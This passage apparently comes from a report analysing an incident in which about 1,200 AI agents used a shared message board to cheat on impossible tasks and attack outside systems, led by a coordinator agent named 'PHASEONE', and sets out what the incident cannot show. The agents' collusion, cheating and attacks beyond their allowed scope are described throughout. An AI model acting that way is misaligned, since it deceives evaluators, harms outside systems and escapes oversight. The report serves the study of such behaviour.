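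Many transcripts contained open discussion of cheating, so reviewing them one at a time would still have been worthwhile. But a reviewer couldn't have learned from a single transcript that hundreds of agents were working on the same attack. Even Wijk and colleagues at first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some project. They learned that it was an agent's name, usually the coordinator's, only on their third visit, when they had nearly all the transcripts.

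### What one incident can't show

The incident doesn't show how often agents form such groups. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined this one, but many of the others may never have had a reason to look for help. The 90% participation rate applies only to agents that were already using the board, so it can't be used to predict what a typical agent would do.

The incident also provides no way to separate the causes, because impossible tasks, large budgets, a shared repository, missing safeguards and a model trained to persist and collaborate were all present at once. OpenAI reports that the tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary tests with the instructions and software it uses in its products. But OpenAI doesn't say whether agents could communicate in those tests, so the results may not show how a group would behave.

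It is also uncertain how much working together helped. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things no similar agent could have done alone, and some experiments did require one agent to fail while others watched. But they had no truly isolated agents for comparison, and they acknowledge that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. To measure the difference, a tester would have to run the same tasks in a secure copy of the environment, with the message board in only half of the runs.
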